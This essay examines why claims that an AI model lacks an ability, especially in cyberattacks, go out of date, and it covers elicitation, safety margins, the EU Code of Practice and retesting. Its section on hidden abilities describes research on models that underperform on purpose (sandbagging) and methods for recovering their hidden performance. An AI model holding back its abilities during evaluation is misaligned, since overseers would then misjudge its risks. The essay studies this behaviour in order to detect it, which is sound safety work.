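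Restricting access to a model means fewer people can misuse a hidden ability, but also that fewer independent researchers can discover that the original evaluation was wrong. Sperisen and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as a restricted-access model, so if outsiders haven't reported an ability in it, that is weaker evidence that the ability is missing than it would be for a model open to everyone.

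Cost is a smaller barrier. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for a new technique usually took less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate that the computation used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Changing only the harness requires no training, though it can make each use of the model up to about 100 times more expensive. These estimates exclude labour, but in Palisade's first contest an unmodified Claude Code solved as many challenges as a harness that had taken 500 hours to build.

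Some methods require more skill than others. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. The agents in Princeton's experiment, however, improved without expert help by using feedback from the exercises.

People who find a better method may also keep it to themselves. None of the nine offensive-AI startups that Palisade invited to its first contest took part, despite a prize pool of $7,500. Petrov and Volkov suspect that these startups either served particular clients and didn't need to prove themselves in public, or had already proved themselves in bug bounty programmes. Goemans and colleagues warn that some actors have reasons not to disclose improvements. An evaluator who follows only published results may therefore learn of a reversal long after it has happened.

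### What a plateau rules out

Evaluators often stop when further effort brings little improvement, and it is natural to read the levelling-off as the model's limit. Wei and colleagues found diminishing returns from both more attempts and longer attempts on three collections of hacking exercises. They refer to earlier research in which the average score over k attempts follows a curve that can be written as

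score@k ≈ e^(−a / k^b)

where a and b are positive numbers. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 37% with one attempt, 73% with ten, 90% with a hundred and 97% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, but the curve still approaches 100%, so diminishing returns alone do not prove that there is a lower ceiling.

Scores do sometimes stop rising with more attempts. On the corrected memory corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored no higher with twenty attempts than with ten, but a different harness, Naptime, then raised its score. The plateau showed only that more attempts could add little in the original harness. Wei and colleagues also noticed that longer attempts helped less when agents kept repeating the same command or filled the context window. Both problems can make a model seem to have reached its limit.

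An evaluator may not need to know the exact limit of a model's abilities if the model is far enough from being dangerous. *Safety Cases* accepts that testers will probably miss the best harness for a task, so it recommends showing a margin of safety. For example, a developer could show that a model fails even at much easier versions of a cyberattack. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar buffer, in which protective measures take effect before a model reaches the level evaluators consider dangerous.

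A low score alone does not show that a model is far from being able to do a task. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests, but it needed only room to reason, tools and another try to succeed. A model is more likely to be far from capable of a task if it also fails at simpler ones in a harness without obvious handicaps.

### Testing elicitation on abilities that researchers have hidden

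Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a limited set of examples, is a more demanding check than prompting. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that evaluators should alter the model itself as well as its inputs, because they cannot try every input and the worst behaviour they observe is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

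To find out how much fine-tuning misses, researchers need models whose true abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated much weaker ones. In the programming test, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to restore the better performance without using the password, and compared the result with the models' performance when given the password.

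On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. The recovered skill also carried over to types of problem the demonstrations had not covered. This answers part of the argument for a short shelf life, because a model that still fails after good fine-tuning is less likely to have an ability that a better prompt would reveal.

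The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. With examples from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but did not regain its full ability, however many examples it saw. Reinforcement learning often worked without expert demonstrations if the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model already gave reasonably good ones. This makes it useful for hacking tests, where a computer can check for a flag or a crash. But training has little to reward if the model almost never succeeds.

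Fine-tuning also does not account for most of what caused the reversals in this field. Greenblatt and colleagues state that fine-tuning does not help estimate how much a model could gain from tools, a harness or a very large training run. For example, fine-tuning GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's one-line answer format would not have shown what the model could do with a debugger. Goemans and colleagues add that a government might have a private collection of software flaws to train on, which would give the government better demonstrations than any evaluator has.

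In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute and its collaborators made the check harder by having one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team try to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when they could train them. But training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every model that had underperformed on purpose.

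The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been holding back. This is not a drawback for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, because hidden abilities and poorly elicited ones both make the score too low. The demonstration had to come from a task on which the models were holding back, since training on other tasks did not restore their performance. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities locked by a password may be easier to recover than those of a model that holds back for its own reasons.

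Researchers have since found another way to recover hidden abilities. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark of elicitation methods, had concluded that fine-tuning worked but that steering a model's internal activity did not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, overturned much of that conclusion. Their method changes the internal state h, a long list of numbers, while the model is running:

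h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here v is the direction along which the model's state differs between performing well and holding back, and t* is the value along that direction when it performs well. The formula replaces the current value with t*. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. On three of the benchmark's own models, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. These results overturned a claim about an elicitation method that was based on failed attempts, much as earlier results had overturned such claims about models.

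The experiment also shows how a flat result can mislead. In one small model, the value along v was −28 when the ability was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the inserted value was about 60% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, then rose sharply. Someone who stopped halfway would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that the method did not work.

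Le and colleagues' method also failed on a model treated with circuit-breaking, which diverts the model's internal activity again at every step, even though they knew how the unlocked model behaved. The method also needs a few examples of the model's internal state when it performs well. An evaluator who has only seen the model fail would have to construct them, perhaps from correct answers. Fine-tuning remains the usual check. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), published in November, calls it the most widely adopted approach and a strong one.

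### From a solved exercise to real harm

When a model solves exercises that it previously failed, the earlier failure is no longer evidence that the model is too weak to carry out the attack the exercises represent. But solving them does not show that the model can carry out the attack, which may require things the exercises leave out.

Meta's test programs always contained a flaw, but an attacker who studies a real system may find nothing. Real systems also react to attacks. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords, so an agent that needs ten attempts may get only three. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the institute's simulated networks, criticises capture-the-flag exercises for their limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring. AISI built its own ranges partly for this reason, but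 even these had no active defenders when it tested GPT-5.5.

Scores fall when a task's steps must be done in sequence. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but completed a 32-step attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Rodriguez and colleagues divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the final aim, such as stealing data. They argue that the main danger of AI is that it could make the expensive stages cheap. On this view, a reversal in vulnerability discovery matters most for attacks held back by the cost of finding a flaw, and less for an attacker who already has a stolen password.

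They also found, less reassuringly, that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected gathering information, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in. A model could therefore become more dangerous at the neglected stages without its score on the usual exercises changing.

Evidence from real software answers the objection that exercises always contain a flaw to find. Examples include Big Sleep's discovery in SQLite and Google's 2026 statistics on vulnerabilities. In an AISI trial, a model found a way to exploit a misconfiguration in a real system by chaining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI ran the experiment with several leading models, and each found something worth fixing.

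That last result is more informative than a single well-known discovery because it includes all the models tried. It disproves any general claim that AI cannot find flaws outside exercises, but it does not show how often an attacker would succeed, since AISI was looking for weaknesses to repair and nobody was trying to stop the models.

Defenders can use the same ability. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes work on applying frontier models safely to cyber defence across government. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out whatever AI adds to defence, so a higher attack score does not by itself mean more attacks will succeed.

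They recommend tests in which people actively defend the system, but acknowledge that these are much harder and more expensive to build. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that failed against an expert team might still succeed against a small company where nobody monitors the alarms.

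## How to state and date a claim that a model cannot do something

A failed test is less likely to mislead people if evaluators report that a particular model had failed at particular tasks by a given date, and specify the tools, prompts, number of attempts, budget and amount of elicitation. The claim "AI cannot do this" omits all of these conditions, so a single success by any model in any harness refutes it.

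A later success does not refute the conditional version. Meta's 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo is still an accurate record of how the model did when it had to answer at once and without tools, although Naptime later raised the score to 1.00. But a company deciding whether to release a model must also judge what users with other tools and larger budgets will be able to do. That judgement becomes less reliable over time, for the reasons in the four-premise argument for a short shelf life, so it needs a date, a margin for error and a plan for retesting.

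### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose a report concludes that "AI cannot find flaws in large programs". The test in the right-hand column is invented, but any real evaluator would have the same kind of details.

| Part of the claim | Overbroad version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "AI" | Model Q, the version of March 2026 |
| Result | "cannot find" | Found none of 10, with 10 attempts at each |
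| Tasks | "flaws in large programs" | 10 known memory flaws in programs of over 100,000 lines |
| Harness and tools | Not stated | A command line, a debugger and a code browser, with compaction and no web access |
| Prompt | Not stated | Told the agent to make the program crash (full text published) |
| Budget | Not stated | 20 million tokens per attempt |
| Elicitation | Not stated | Two engineers improved the harness for three weeks on 75 other flaws, and the last week's work gained nothing |
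| Date | Not stated | Tests ended on 12 June 2026 |

The full claim is too long for a headline, but this shorter version works: "In June 2026, Model Q found none of ten known flaws in large programs, with a debugger and 20 million tokens per attempt." A reader whose model has web access or 200 million tokens per attempt can see that the test does not cover their situation.

The rewritten claim also shows how small the test was. If the agent could solve 26% of such tasks, it would still fail all ten tasks in a random sample about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05.

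It helps to report what the agent could do under the same conditions. If Model Q found 9 of 15 flaws in small programs, the harness can evidently run programs and submit answers, so the model's failures on large programs are more likely due to their size. If it found none of the flaws in small programs either, the harness may be at fault. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list a low success rate on relatively easy tasks as a warning sign.

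### How often published papers give the conditions

To measure how far academic papers fall short of this, *Frontier Lag* used a language model to extract details from papers that test AI on medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text gave the date of the test. A publication date or a model's release date did not count. About half of the abstracts generalised their findings to "AI" as a class.

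Papers also often omitted other conditions. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Practice varies, though. *Frontier Lag* cites an audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which about half gave the date and about half the exact prompt.

The researchers used the Epoch AI Capabilities Index to measure how old or weak the tested models were. The index combines results from many tests into one score for each model. It assigns 150 to GPT-5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the test. When GPT-5 was the best model, that gap would have meant testing a model that scored about 139.5, which is weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

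The 10.45-point gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date and the researchers had to estimate one. If their estimate was too late, they compared the paper's model with models that did not yet exist when it was tested, which makes the gap look too large. For the 746 papers with a stated date and an indexed model, the median gap was 3.52 points. But papers that report a test date may also use newer models, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

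The researchers caution that how far a model was behind the frontier does not show how wrong a paper's finding is. The index measures general capability, so it cannot predict how a better model would have done on that paper's task.

A claim that a model cannot do something often lacks only a few necessary words. *Frontier Lag* imagines a study in which GPT-4o mini, tested without reasoning, tools or web search, does badly at clinical diagnosis. The abstract refers to language models in general, a newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor reasonably believes it. Naming the model and the three missing aids would have prevented this. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, for journals and funders to require.

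### Elicitation before a failure counts

A failure with a bad harness is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task, even if the harness is fully described. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2025, describes how the institute's teams try to get the best from a model. They establish a baseline score, choose a method of analysis and run a pilot study. They then try different prompts, tools and harnesses, and fix any glaring failures. They also record what did not help, to avoid repeating work. This record is important evidence for a claim of inability because it shows which improvements someone has already tried.

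Evaluators should make these improvements on different tasks from the ones they report results on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and public bodies, suggests dividing a test's tasks into three parts: two to five for free exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final measurement. It calls failing to separate these parts one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guidance mainly covers tests that do not involve agents, but notes that many of its practices apply to agents too.

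Tuning an agent on the final tasks usually makes a model look better than it is, but fitting the agent too closely to practice tasks can make it do worse on new ones. A failure on the final tasks may therefore reflect this overfitting rather than the model's limits. METR recommends checking for this by running a less heavily tuned agent on the final tasks.

The guidance also warns that companies may serve the same model in different forms, for example with a shorter context window or with its weights stored less precisely to save computing power, so a failure may come from a degraded copy. Evaluators can catch this by comparing some early results with the developer's published scores, and should record which provider they used.

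Once the agent has failed, someone has to read the trajectories. METR sorts failures into three types and treats each differently.

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix the problem on practice tasks, then counts any failures that remain |
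| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fixes the problem either way |

METR based these types of failure on experience and had not tested them experimentally. Its "real" failures include some that a better harness could fix with enough work, so even a real failure does not prove that the model cannot do the task. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it. Palisade's five weeks of work on GPT-4o show how much such an effort can raise a score.

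The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that its tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. Rather than read them all, evaluators can have a language model search them for problems, then check a sample of its findings by hand. AISI suggests doing more elicitation if the search turns up many refusals, and repairing the test environment if the agent could not use its tools.

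The claim is even stronger if the score stopped rising as evaluators added more tokens, attempts and work on the harness, but only within the range they tested.

### What changed when governments varied the conditions

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the same international network tried to find out which conditions matter. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two downloadable models, identified only as E and F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 of the InterCode exercises. They normally gave each agent ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one condition at a time.

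| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Two alternative prompts | No significant effect on success |
| No Python tool, or no command-line tool | No significant effect on success |
| 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| More randomness in the model's output | Lower scores for one of the two models |

Repeated attempts mattered more. Model E solved 49% of the InterCode exercises on some attempts but not others, and Model F 57%. A test with one attempt per exercise would have recorded many of these as failures. The estimates became more precise over the first five attempts, but going from five to ten added little precision.

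Noting that an agent reached its token limit is not enough, because a larger budget may not help. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget barely helped because the agent often repeated plans that had already failed. AISI's newer models benefited from much larger budgets, so this result may apply only to weaker models.

Removing the Python tool did little harm, partly because the agents ran Python from the command line instead. But on InterCode this took 13 times as many tokens for Model E and 120 times as many for Model F. Under a tight token limit, the missing tool might have caused many more failures.

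The trajectories suggest that faults in the test environment caused some of the remaining failures, although the prompt, tools and budget made little difference. A keyword search found signs of such faults, including missing files and failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one exercise, the instructions named a file `encrypt.txt` when it was really `encrypt.py`, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, and at least one agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser.

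A keyword match does not prove that the fault caused the failure, and Seah and colleagues thought that more capable models would probably have found another way to solve these tasks. But every variation ran in the same environment, so a fault there could have remained whatever the prompts, tools and budgets. Repeated failure despite small changes is good evidence that a model cannot do a task only if somebody has also checked what the runs have in common.

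### Safety margins and reasons to retest

The judgement accompanying the record has to allow for later improvements, usually through a safety margin. For example, if an agent becomes dangerous once it can solve half of a set of tasks, a company might act when its agent solves a fifth.

Nobody has established how large the margin should be. Elicitation may be worth up to twenty times more training computation, a figure the AI Security Institute also cites. If so, a developer would need grounds to think that even a model trained with that much more computation would stay below the dangerous level. A margin in percentage points is less reliable, as the buffer overflow tests showed.

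Evaluators can also list with a claim the events that would prompt them to test it again. Each event changes a particular condition, so the first retest can be narrow.

| Event | Condition it changes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A useful new tool appears | Tools | Rerun failed tasks in which the agent lacked such a tool |
| A new harness does well on similar tasks | Harness and prompt | Run a sample of the failed tasks in the new harness |
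| Tokens become cheaper | Budget | Extend the attempts that ended at the token limit |
| The developer plans to release the weights | Who can retrain the model | Fine-tune the model and test it before the release |

A fall in token prices is easy to overlook because the model and the harness stay the same. If the price falls by 90%, the money that bought Model Q's 20 million tokens would buy 200 million. Evaluators should therefore state the budget in money as well as tokens.

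New models are not on the list, since a new model's success is no evidence about the old one.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Other industries already treat safety arguments as documents that need upkeep. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and developers are supposed to maintain one from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

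The template by Goemans and colleagues applies this idea to hacking. It breaks the claim that a system creates no unacceptable risk into smaller claims, until each is specific enough for a test to support. One of these is that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model, which means ruling out both insufficient effort by the evaluators and sandbagging by the model. Goemans and colleagues also want an independent reviewer to check the elicitation records and transcripts.

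The template also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as secrecy about better techniques. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for new techniques and setting cautious thresholds in case some stay hidden, but they don't specify how large that safety margin should be.

Goemans and colleagues have the developer monitor how people use the system and what new attacks appear, rather than setting a retest interval. When circumstances change, the developer follows a written procedure for revising the safety case. A second procedure covers taking the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A fixed retest date would leave less room for delay than a rule that depends on the developer noticing a problem.

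### The EU Code and company frameworks

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more specific duties. The code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission was due to start enforcing against them in August 2026. In a statement on the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the people who led the drafting name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind.

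A company that follows the Code writes its own framework for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The framework normally has to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one that the company's model has not reached. Saying that a model has not reached a level means claiming that it cannot do something, so these frameworks depend on the quality of elicitation.

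The Code accordingly requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. This elicitation should match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects others to use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the Code's examples of elicitation, which include changing the harness, tools, prompts and amount of computation, and fine-tuning the model. It compares these requirements with what eight AI companies reported about their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes that Anthropic used flexible token limits in hacking tests and reported some scores @5 in tests on biological and other weapons.

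Companies must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signs of faults appeared in 40% of Model F's failures. If a fault affected 40% of attempts in a test, five samples would include at least one affected attempt about 92% of the time. If it affected 13%, they would include one about 50% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

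The Code requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, but lets the company choose its size. The company must also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. That description could include a list of retest triggers like the one above.

| Document | Safety margin | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|
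| METR's guidelines | Evaluators declare that theirs is sufficient | Ideally, another team later tries to improve the score |
| Goemans and colleagues' template | Cautious thresholds, with no stated size | When monitoring reveals a new risk, with no fixed interval |
| EU Code | Required, with no stated size | Lighter tests at trigger points, and a full assessment before release and under certain later conditions |

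The Code also requires a company to review its framework at least every 12 months. This review covers the company's procedures, and the company could complete it without rerunning an old model.

### The cost of retesting

One objection is that retesting every model whenever a better harness appears would cost too much. AISI's hacking exercises cost about $3,550 per model, so retesting ten models four times a year would cost about $142,000, plus the pay of anyone who improves the harness or reads the trajectories. Small research groups could not afford this, and large ones would have less time to test new models.

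Under the Code, companies run lighter tests between full assessments. They choose the trigger points, which can depend on how much time has passed, the computation available to users or the model's access to tools. If one of these tests reveals a change, they investigate further. They need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate to the risk.

But the Code exempts these lighter tests from its detailed testing standards, including the duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation. A company could rerun an automated test in its old harness, get the same score and miss an improvement that a new harness would have revealed. A better light test reruns a few tasks that the model failed before, using the best harness now available.

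One success on such a task is enough to reopen the claim, but a few more failures add little evidence that it still holds. Cheaper versions of tests therefore seem more useful for detecting that a claim has failed than for confirming it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether they count as good practice.

Most claims that a model cannot do something don't need regular retesting. A paper on GPT-4o mini needs a date and a description of the test, so readers can judge whether the result is out of date. The expense of retesting is easier to justify when a company keeps a model on sale on the grounds that it cannot do something dangerous. If the company will not pay to retest the model, it should stop relying on that claim and show that its safeguards would work even if the model had the ability.
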